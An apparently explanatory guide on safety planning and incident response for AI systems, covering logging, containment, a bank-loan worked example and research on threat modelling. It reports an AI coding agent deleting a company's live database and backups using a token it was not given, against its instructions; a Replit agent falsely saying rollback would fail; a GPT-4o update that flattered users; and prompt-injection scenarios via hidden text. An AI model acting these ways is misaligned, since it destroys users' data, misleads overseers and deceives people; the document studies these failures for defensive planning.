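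Abuse and privacy cases are hard to automate because the meaning of a message often depends on facts outside it. "I know where you live now" could come from a friend bringing a housewarming present or from a violent former partner. In 2024 Zunger said that people absolutely had to review abuse reports because computers couldn't yet do it. AI has improved a lot since then, and Microsoft now uses it to examine more output than people could read and to summarize discussions for incident staff. But even a better model can't determine who sent the message if the records lack the fact that would settle it. The agency can automate supporting work, such as finding earlier messages from the same sender, and have an employee phone the tenant.

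These cases can also harm the reviewers, who may spend days looking at violent or exploitative material. Microsoft advises planning breaks and handovers before an incident starts.

### What to record and watch

When ordinary software fails, an investigator can often reproduce the fault by repeating the input. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so the team needs a record of what happened the first time. In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends logging prompts and their context, attributing each action to its source, and recording when untrusted material has influenced an output.

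For each reply, the letting agency would need to keep the tenant's message, everything else the model received, the model's version, the tools it used and the name of anyone who approved the draft. Suppose the agent tells a tenant that the rent is £900 when it is £700. If the log contains only the question and the answer, nobody can tell whether a clerk mistyped the rent, the model invented the figure or a stranger planted a false note in the agent's memory, and each of these causes needs a different repair.

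The agent also needs its own account. If it sends mail through an employee's account, the log will show that the employee sent it.

Full logs also create a privacy risk. They would include the email from the tenant who wants to leave her violent husband, and more people could read it there. Microsoft notes that the usual privacy measures, such as keeping few logs and deleting them early, leave investigators with less evidence, and advises resolving this conflict before an incident. The agency might keep the full text for 30 days, let only two named people open it, and then keep only the times, recipients and tools. But it could not fully investigate a leak that it discovered after two months.

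Alarms designed to catch intruders will miss many AI failures. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The incidents came from press reports and predate today's agents, so the share may be different now.

Some failures also develop too gradually to set off an alarm. In data drift, a system's inputs slowly change from those its builders had in mind, for example because more of the agency's tenants write in Polish. The model can also change when the supplier updates it. Each reply may look fine on its own, so the team has to watch rates, such as how often employees reject drafts. If they normally reject 8 of 200 drafts a day, chance alone would produce more than 16 rejections on fewer than one day in 200, so a day with 17 is worth investigating.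 But employees reject only the errors they notice, so the agency should also send the agent the same set of test messages every week and compare its replies with correct ones.

### Failures nobody predicted

The team also needs a plan that works when nobody knows what is wrong. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. This describes what to do with the system in the meantime. The agency could choose among four measures:

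- Shut off one feature. If the agent can't book repairs, employees book them and the agent continues to answer questions.
- Require approval for every reply. This helps only with mistakes that employees can see.
- Roll back to last week's model and instructions. This leaves any false notes in the agent's memory, so the agency may have to restore an earlier copy of the memory too.
- Switch the agent off and answer the mail by hand.

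All four need preparation. The agency can't roll back to a model that its supplier has withdrawn, so it should find out how long old versions remain available. If the agent answers 400 messages a day and an employee can answer 60, switching the agent off creates work for seven people. The agency needs to decide beforehand which messages can wait.

Microsoft responds to failures in its AI systems in three stages. In the first hour, staff try to reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the protection. They then correct the cause, which can take longer because the earlier measures limit the harm in the meantime.

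Afterwards they keep monitoring the model, because its answers vary and one successful test proves little. If a fault affects 1% of replies, ten tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and 300 tests will miss it about 5% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

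OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to reward the model in training, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Robert Hansen, a Google engineer quoted in Zunger's 2022 article, attributes most catastrophes to this pattern of "survivable failures stacking on top of each other".

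Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

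OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no measure for it. The trial with users could even have favored a sycophantic model, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Anyone writing down how the company would notice sycophancy would have needed a different measure.

The release was complete on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Some users had the flattering model for about five days.

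OpenAI responded quickly once it decided to act, and the response worked because the company still had an earlier version to restore. Neither account mentions a threshold, set in advance, for withdrawing the update. They also don't estimate how many people acted on the model's advice, and a rollback couldn't undo those actions.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the numbers look good.
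- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Repeating a target-first pass as the product's use changed would have raised that question. The programmer Simon Willison had called the company's first account "relatively thin", but he compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025). In Zunger's method, teams use these reviews to extend their response plans.

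### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A year later, on 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account of what happened.

Gizmochina reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in the login details. Without asking anyone, it searched the company's code, found an access token (a password for programs) in a separate file, and used it to delete a storage volume. That single command to the hosting company, Railway, removed both the database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions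 not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The deletion took nine seconds, so no employee could have stopped it. Restoring the business took 30 hours, and ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that fully reconstructing the data was expected to take weeks. Crane's post on X drew 4.5 million views, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion. Most small companies can't count on such attention, so a response plan should include an emergency contact at each supplier.

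When an agent can do damage this quickly, recovery depends on a backup it can't reach. Google's BS2 system keeps tape copies for a similar reason, because a software bug could damage every disk copy at once but wouldn't reach the tapes.

In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the customer that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Staff should therefore check an agent's account of the damage. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. But at PocketOS, a separate test environment didn't protect the live data, because the agent found a token that worked outside it.

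### Official guidance

American guidance on AI incidents is voluntary and unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) revised its general guide to incident response in April 2025, but the guide is for cybersecurity incidents. The flattering update wasn't one, since nobody attacked anything. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) list sycophancy under a separate heading for harm from misuse or malfunction, and say NIST plans guidance on both kinds of incident. In November 2026, NIST still described the planned update to the general guide as future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American agencies' new term for AI.

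In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Its checklist covers what happened, how it was detected, and which systems and users it affected, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA says all actions under the playbook are voluntary, as quoted in CDO Magazine.

The most detailed advice on agents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October with the National Security Agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them. Its ten practices fall into five stages:

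- Prepare: limit what agents can reach, build a fast way to stop them, define levels of severity, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems.
- Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
- Respond: preserve the evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: check and strengthen the containment before restarting the agent.
- Report: work with the people affected, notify the government and inform the public.

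The document covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The PocketOS deletion fits this definition. A leak caused by hidden text in an invoice doesn't, because the agencies count an attacker's order as an instruction. A company that planned only for control incidents would therefore need separate plans for prompt injection and for a model that flatters people.

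Many companies don't seem to have response plans for AI failures. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their playbooks for AI incidents. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. Neither gives figures. Even CISA had to write a playbook during a security incident of its own, according to kamal (2026) in *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook*.

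A small company can adopt some of the October practices at little cost, such as setting criteria for near-misses as well as incidents. If an employee of the letting agency notices another tenant's address in a draft and deletes it, no one is harmed. But the agent can still find addresses, and the agency will learn this only if the employee reports the draft.

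## A worked example: the safety plan for a bank-loan assistant

Zunger's example of a full analysis is an AI tool for bank loan officers. Zunger introduced it in the May 2025 post and worked through it in an accompanying video. The tool is also the first case in InformIT's *Building Safer Technology* (2027), a safety engineering handbook that includes a sample plan for it in an appendix.

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 personal loan applications a month. Software collects each applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit record. A language model summarises them on one page, and one of 20 loan officers decides whether to approve the loan. Later, the bank looks at who repaid and revises its lending criteria.

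### From the data to the decision

The system-first pass can follow an application through these stages. Zunger's post gives general rules, which would apply to the loan assistant like this:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Zunger's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A figure is wrong, or doesn't mean what the next program expects. | Define exactly what each figure means. |
| Analysis | The summary invents an income, omits a debt or stresses the wrong facts. | Build a large set of test cases that covers normal use, confused users and attackers. |
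| Presentation | The officer misunderstands a correct summary. | Put a lot of work into making the screen clear. |
| Decision | Officers apply the criteria differently or accept a bad summary. | Give a random sample of cases to several reviewers. Send disagreements and large loans to experienced staff. |
| Revision | The system rewards qualities that the bank never meant to reward. | Log decisions and compare what drives them with what the bank intended. |

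Three applicants show what happens with Zunger's misread employment figure, when the analysis receives the average length of each job instead of the average continuous employment:

| Applicant | Last five years | Average continuous employment | Average length of each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | One job throughout | 60 months | 60 months |
| Consultant | Ten six-month contracts without a gap | 60 months | 6 months |
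| Job-seeker | 30 months in one job, then 30 months out of work | 30 months | 30 months |

The consultant now looks much less reliable than the job-seeker. The mistake is easy to miss because both figures are in months and are identical for the other two applicants. The assistant would pass if the team tested it only on applicants like those two.

A precise definition would prevent the mistake. It could specify that programmers must join consecutive jobs before averaging, and include the consultant as an example. Zunger adds that changing one component often solves a problem in another. If the officer's screen showed the consultant's jobs on a timeline, the officer could see there were no gaps even if the figure was wrong.

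The lending criteria need testing too. Zunger wants the people who write a policy to supply some of the test cases, because its meaning can get lost on the way to the engineers. Several reviewers then judge each case independently, and the team rewrites the criteria until the reviewers agree with each other and with what the bank meant. Suppose the bank wants applicants with a "stable income", and one test case is a ski instructor who earns £30,000 every winter and nothing in summer. If the reviewers disagree about the instructor, the criterion is too unclear for the model to apply as the bank intends. The bank could fix this by replacing "stable income" with "a similar total income in each of the last three years". Zunger suggests using AI to add more cases, as long as people decide the right answer to each.

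Zunger wants a person to check the AI's work only at the points where a new hire would need someone experienced to check theirs, not at every stage. In its March 2026 post, Microsoft also recommends deciding what the AI should show at those points so that the person can tell whether it is on track. If a payslip and a bank statement give different incomes, for example, the loan assistant could stop and show the officer both documents instead of choosing a figure.

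### Adding the actors and the targets

Most of these failures are accidents. The other two passes add more scenarios, which are extensions of Zunger's example and not part of it.

An applicant could hide a line in an employer's letter that tells the model to describe the income as secure. The usual defences against prompt injection apply, but limiting the actions the model can take won't help much, because the applicant only needs a more favourable summary. The bank could have ordinary software take the income from its records of deposits and put it on the officer's screen, where the model can't change it. This would also help against a forged payslip, which needs no hidden instructions because an accurate summary would repeat the false information.

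A loan officer could help a friend by leaving out a document that shows a debt, or by running the summary several times and keeping the most favourable version. The bank can log every run and keep every document. It can also assign applications at random, so a friend's application has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that officer. If the officer asks a colleague to swap files, the bank should find out why.

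The people at risk include anyone whose income looks unusual on paper, such as the consultant, the ski instructor, a parent returning to work or an immigrant with no local credit record. They also include people who get loans they can't afford. Neither the officer nor the applicant is likely to question an approval, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the borrower stops paying.

An applicant the bank wrongly refuses can respond only if they know what went wrong. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. But a consultant whose refusal letter says "length of employment" will probably assume the bank dislikes short contracts. If the letter says "average employment: 6 months", she can see the mistake. The bank should therefore quote the figures it used and explain how to correct them.

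The bank finds out when a borrower stops paying, but it is unlikely to discover wrongful refusals by itself because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it revises its criteria using repayment records alone, it could keep refusing consultants for years.

### The written plan

In a post on written safety plans, Microsoft recommends starting with the problem the system is meant to solve. The team then outlines the solution, lists what can go wrong, and records what it will do about each item. Zunger warns that without a short description of the system, the plan will be "illegible to future readers, including yourself". The bank's plan might contain these entries:

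| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut the time an officer spends reading an application from 40 minutes to 15, without making good applicants less likely to get a loan. |
| System | Software collects the documents, a model summarises them and an officer decides. The model doesn't score applicants or recommend a decision. |
| Failures | An employment figure has the wrong meaning. The summary invents an income, omits a debt or follows hidden text. An officer doesn't check the summary or favours a friend. A wrongly refused applicant never learns why. |
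| Measures | Data definitions, test cases, original documents beside the summary, a second officer for loans over £20,000, and random cross-checks. |
| Surprises | Any officer can switch off the assistant. Officers then read the documents themselves until the head of lending turns it back on. |
| Stopping points | The reasons for not doing more about each failure. |
| Upkeep | The product manager updates the plan after every change and reviews it every three months. |

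The entry on surprises should estimate the extra work officers would have without the assistant. Each of the 1,000 applications would take 25 minutes longer, adding about 21 hours a month for each officer. The bank must either accept a queue or know who it can call in to help.

The team can check the plan for gaps by putting the failures in rows and the measures in columns:

| Failure | Data definitions | Test cases | Original documents | Second officer for large loans | Random cross-checks |
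|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment figure has the wrong meaning | Make it rarer | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Summary invents an income | – | Make it rarer | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Summary omits a debt | – | Make it rarer | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Hidden text improves the summary | – | Make it rarer | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
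| Officer doesn't check the summary | – | – | – | May catch it | May catch it |
| Officer favours a friend | – | – | – | May catch it | May catch it |
| Wrongly refused applicant never learns why | – | – | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because all five measures concern what happens inside the bank. The team needs a sixth measure, the letter that quotes the figures and explains how to correct them. The team might have missed this gap if it had looked only at a list of five sensible measures.

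A row with entries can still offer weak protection. For loans of £20,000 or less, only the cross-checks might catch an officer who favours friends. If the officer does this three times a year and the bank checks 5% of decisions at random, the bank has an 86% chance of missing all three. It should therefore assign applications to officers at random as well.

The table also doesn't show how one failure can disable a measure. The original documents may show that the summary omitted a debt, but an officer who trusts the summary won't open them. For each entry, the team should ask what has to go right for the measure to work.

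### How many decisions to cross-check

Zunger recommends sending a random sample of decisions to several reviewers, who can be people or AI systems, and tracking how often they agree. The right number depends on how common an error the bank wants to find. If a share *p* of decisions contains the error, and a reviewer who sees one recognises it with probability *d*, then the chance of finding at least one in *n* randomly chosen decisions is

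1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the bank needs to check this many:

| Share of decisions with the error | If the reviewer recognises every error | If the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If the bank checks 50 decisions a month, it needs three months to find an error that affects 2% of them, even with a perfect reviewer.

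In practice it may take much longer, because careful officers also disagree about borderline cases, so a single disagreement proves little. Suppose they normally disagree about 5% of applications and a new fault raises this to 7%. The bank would have to check about 820 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 a month, that would take more than 16 months.

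The bank can do much better by using the results of the target-first pass to choose some of the sample. Suppose consultants and other contractors make up 4% of applicants, and the misread figure causes the wrong decision for half of them. The error then affects only 2% of all decisions, but a reviewer who checked five contractors' applications would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. Every month, the bank could check five applications from each group on its list, along with the random sample, which might reveal problems that nobody expected.

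Zunger uses agreement between reviewers to measure whether the criteria are clear enough to give consistent answers, but reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If two reviewers read the same summary that gives the consultant's average length of employment as six months, both will probably refuse the loan. At least one of them should work from the original documents without seeing the summary.

The bank shouldn't treat its officers' decisions as the right answers either. *AI Innovation for Credit* (Morse, 2024) cites a randomised experiment in car lending by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans assessed by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The experiment didn't test AI summaries, and profits and defaults don't show how many good applicants a lender refused. But the result is a reason to check officers' decisions as well as the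 model's work. When a reviewer and an officer disagree, someone more experienced should decide from the documents, as Zunger advises.

### Keeping the plan current

Microsoft advises teams to draft the plan early, when it may be no more than a list, and to develop it along with the product. Zunger wants it updated whenever the system or its circumstances change. If the bank starts using the assistant for small-business owners, the employment figure may have no clear meaning for self-employed applicants, so the team has to redefine it and add test cases. If the supplier updates the model, the team should run all the test cases again. In a recession, many more applicants will have gaps in their employment, and a rule that used to affect few people may affect thousands.

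Other people should read the plan too. Microsoft points out that colleagues and managers may know of risks the team has missed, and that reviewing the plan together helps everyone agree on what to do if something goes wrong. Zunger says a formal reviewer should check whether the plan covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the proposed solutions make sense.

A company with many systems will need a standard form for its safety plans, which Microsoft recommends. A form makes plans easier to compare, but a busy team may copy its answers from the last product. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing a failure and asking for evidence. At the bank, the evidence might be the test case about the consultant, last month's cross-checks and a recent refusal letter.

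For security reviews, Microsoft recommends working out how to detect each listed risk and keeping records that show whom a failure affected. If the bank misread the employment figure for four months, it would have processed about 160 contractors' applications and made the wrong decision on 80. It could correct those decisions only if its records showed which figure each summary used.

The same advice lists places that reviewers often overlook, including backups, customer support tools and test systems. If the team built the loan assistant's test cases from real applications, it may have put people's bank statements on a poorly protected test system.

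In Microsoft's post on written plans, Zunger says that people plan more carefully when they have to write the plan down, and that "the rate of errors goes down dramatically". The post gives no figures to support this.

### Legal risk

The bank's plan states that the assistant could cause officers to refuse good applicants. If a consultant who was refused a loan sues, that statement may help her case. Zunger, who isn't a lawyer, warns that even a record of discussing whether to list the danger can increase a company's liability.

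Zunger advises listing the danger anyway and having a good reason for stopping there. He learned to prepare such reasons from Larry Page, one of Google's founders. When someone proposed making a system ten times bigger, Page would ask why not a hundred times, and the person needed a good answer. The bank should be able to say why it cross-checks 50 random decisions a month and not 150. It could answer that if a check takes half an hour, another 100 would take 50 hours, and that checking a few contractors' applications would find the known danger sooner.

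Zunger thinks this argument is much stronger in court if it was already part of the company's procedures. But the company then has to follow those procedures. If the plan promises 50 cross-checks a month and the officers do none in December, the consultant's lawyer can use the plan to show that the bank broke its own rules. Zunger tells companies that couldn't defend their reasons in public that "whatever you are doing is not honest work", and has no other advice for them.

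Court decisions give some support to both the objection and the reply. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a burning Ford Pinto. The evidence showed that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel system was dangerous and didn't fix it, though they could have done so cheaply. This knowledge hurt Ford's case because the company had failed to act on it. A plan that lists a serious danger but leaves the measures blank could hurt the bank in the same way.

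Having no plan offers the bank limited protection, because negligence generally depends on what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen, as well as on what the bank did foresee. The bank also can't hide a danger by sending the plan to its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers but not the underlying facts.

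If the loan assistant counts as credit scoring under the EU's AI Act, its provider will have to keep such a record once the delayed rules apply, because Article 9 requires providers to document how they manage risks.

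## How many failures do people and language models find?

Zunger cites no controlled trial of the three passes. The closest evidence comes from research on related methods, such as STRIDE, and on brainstorming. Researchers have also begun to test software that uses language models to suggest harms.

Many of these studies measure precision, recall or both. Precision is the share of the listed failures that are real, and recall is the share of the real failures that are on the list. Suppose the letting agency's mail agent could fail in 40 ways that matter. If the team lists 30 failures, and 20 of them are among the 40, its precision is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, and its recall is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%.

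Recall is much harder to measure, because somebody has to know all 40 failures. Researchers usually ask experts to write an answer key, so in practice recall is the share of the failures in the key that participants also found.

### Correct threats per hour

For *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 master's students to analyse a home monitoring system that warns its owner of events such as smoke. The students worked in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs, for about two hours. Some teams went through the system diagram element by element, and others went through it one interaction at a time. The experiment repeated an earlier one with 110 students in teams of three to five, who had about four hours. On average, the teams did this well:

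| Experiment | Version of STRIDE | Correct threats per team | Correct threats per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | By element | 14.3 | 4.35 | 62% |
| Original | By interaction | 11.6 | 3.27 | 58% |
| Replication | By element | 5.3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Replication | By interaction | 5.9 | 3.57 | 43% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two versions in speed or precision. Results varied far more between teams than between methods. In the replication, one team listed 8 threats and got 7 right, while another listed 70 and also got 7 right. Two teams got none right. About 35% of the 353 threats in the 22 lists were correct.

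That figure is partly due to strict marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students hadn't described it properly, and a few teams listed many threats with no description. Some of those students may have noticed a real danger, but a product team can't write a plan for an entry that reads only "tampering, database".

The original study counted the threats that students missed and found a significant difference in recall between the two versions. The replication didn't count missed threats. An earlier study of STRIDE by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) concluded that analysts tend to overlook threats when they use it.

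### Twenty-seven threats or thirteen

For *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) watched two teams of professionals analyse a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, listing all the threats before ranking them. A team of four, including a trainee, used a version called eSTRIDE, in which analysts decide what most needs protecting and then look only for threats to that. Each team had up to six hours:

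| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |

The STRIDE team's list was twice as long as the eSTRIDE team's but didn't contain more correct threats. One of its vague entries was "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." For the same threat, the eSTRIDE team wrote down what an attacker could collect and what they could do with it. Thirteen of the 15 vague entries were about low-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team had discussed eight of the 15, thought of a possible attack for each, and decided the attack wouldn't work in practice.

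The eSTRIDE team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four more. The STRIDE team had looked in some of the places where it missed a high-priority threat and found nothing. For example, it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." But it finished about an hour early and found six correct threats of medium or low priority that the eSTRIDE team missed.

Only one team used each method, so the difference could come from the people rather than the methods. For instance, the eSTRIDE team relied more on its expert in the vehicle system, while the STRIDE team relied more on written material. Still, the case shows that counting entries is a poor way to compare two analyses.

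The two lists also give a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Six correct threats appear on both lists, so the eSTRIDE team found half of the STRIDE team's 12. It found 13 threats in total, and if those were also half of all the threats that existed, there were about 26. The teams found 19 different threats between them, which leaves about seven that neither found. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true number was probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

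A product team can estimate how many failures it has missed without having a complete list to check against. Suppose two employees of the letting agency list failures separately, one finding 20 and the other 18, with 9 on both lists. Together they have found 29 different failures. The estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 9 = 40, so they should expect to have missed at least 11.

### Working alone and working together

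Adding people to a team doesn't increase its output in proportion. The teams in the original STRIDE experiment were about twice as large as the pairs in the replication, but they found correct threats only about a quarter faster. This comparison is weak because the students and their training also differed, but research on brainstorming gives better evidence.

In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working alone. In 18 of them, the people working alone produced more ideas in total, not counting duplicates. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

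Diehl and Stroebe then tested several explanations. The most important was that only one member of a group can speak at a time. While the others wait, they may forget an idea, decide not to mention it, or stop thinking of new ones. People in separate rooms produced about half as many ideas when they had to take turns speaking.

The members of a product team should therefore each write a list of possible failures before they meet. The experiments were about social questions, not product failures, but there is no obvious reason why waiting to speak would do less harm in a discussion of failures. Separate lists also make the overlap calculation possible.

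The team still needs to meet to judge and improve what its members wrote. Both teams in the vehicle study tended to find their high-priority threats while working out how an attack would happen, often with information from a colleague. For example, one person at the letting agency might write "the agent sends the wrong door code", and another might know that the office updates its records only overnight.

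#### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington.

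The 1989 experiments don't support a claim that strong. Mitchell and colleagues examined the explanations people gave for an event but didn't check whether they were correct. They also found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, because they were told the event was certain, not because it was set in the past. "This will fail, so how does it happen?" should therefore work about as well as "This has failed, so what happened?"

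Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later tested the premortem itself. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using a premortem or another method, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence could help an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that people found more real problems, because they can also lose confidence in a good plan.

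Zunger's 2022 article *When, not if* similarly tells teams to assume that each failure will happen. The 1989 experiments suggest that this may produce more detailed scenarios, but not that the scenarios will be more accurate.

### What AI threat modelling misses

Security researchers have adapted threat modelling to generative AI, and Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of the new methods for *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They applied each one to a small company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They then compared the results with a list of ten risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Nine of the ten were relevant to this system:

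| Risk | Methods that found it |
|---|---|
| Leaks of sensitive information | All three |
| Tampering with data or models | All three |
| Requests that use up the system's resources | All three |
| Prompt injection | Two |
| Compromised components from other companies | None |
| Unsafe use of the model's output | None |
| Too much power for the model | None |
| Leaks of the model's standing instructions | None |
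| Misinformation | None |

Even the best methods covered only four of the nine. All three deal mainly with attacks on the data and the model, and none covered the possibility that the model might state something false or that an employee might act on it. The system-first pass covers both, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues didn't try it, so their results can't show what it would have missed.

The comparison is also coarse, because a method gets credit for a whole category if it finds one relevant threat. The researchers had to decide which category each threat belonged to, and they left a category blank when the match wasn't clear.

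Seven of the company's staff read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three that comes with software. One wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The staff also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their system for assigning work. None of them had applied the methods, so the ratings don't show how much work the methods would take.

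### People who don't think it concerns them

Companies need to choose a method and persuade people to do the analysis. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each.

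Participants liked the structure of both methods. They noticed that FMEA doesn't prompt analysts to think about how people interact with a system, and they questioned whether either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Some wanted evidence that STPA worked before they would consider it. One researcher mentioned the more basic difficulty of getting people to write down a model of the entire system. A team using Zunger's method will have the same difficulty, because the system-first pass starts with a diagram.

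Many of the obstacles would remain whichever method a company chose. Companies reward product teams for launching products, which an ethical review can delay. In some companies the review is optional. The people who assess a system may not have the power to change it, and some of the changes they recommend would take months or years. A product manager said that FMEA and STPA "are so far from where our engineering culture is at".

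These were first impressions from people who had never used the methods for this purpose. They also worked on ethical risk for a living, so their colleagues are probably less enthusiastic.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing and talking to staff at a technology organisation for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). A governance team there had prepared templates and training, and coached the data scientists who were supposed to use them. Most of the data scientists did as little as they could. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none.

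The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. People who mostly hear about AI that discriminates by race or gender may assume that a project involving neither is safe. A team that assumes this could write "none" in every box of a form covering all three passes.

#### Surprising stories

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change people's minds with stories about harm from their own products. They built a program in which a language model lists the people a product affects, including unlikely ones, and matches them with different kinds of harm. The model writes a story for each match, then revises it to be more surprising, concrete and severe. In one story, maintenance software puts off repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down while the only employee who needs it is inside.

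In the experiment, 29 practitioners listed possible harms from their own projects in two tasks. They did the first without any stories. In the second, 13 people saw ordinary stories from a language model and 16 saw the surprising ones. The averages were:

| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent, first and second task | Harms listed, first and second task | New kinds of harm in the second task |
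|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5, then 8.3 | 1.5, then 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Surprising | 5.4, then 16.6 | 1.3, then 2.3 | 1.4 |

Both groups did the first task without help, so the most useful comparison is between them in the second task. People who saw the surprising stories spent twice as long as the other group and listed a wider variety of harms. One participant had dismissed the whole subject and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, he accepted that a tool for writing code could work worse for programmers who don't write in English.

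The experiment didn't test whether the extra harms were realistic, and people may have taken them from the stories. In a separate check of 240 stories, a language model judged 89% of the surprising ones relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. Even with the surprising stories, people listed only 2.3 harms on average. The stories may be a good way to start an analysis with a reluctant team, but the team would still have to go through its system, actors and targets.

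### Software that suggests harms

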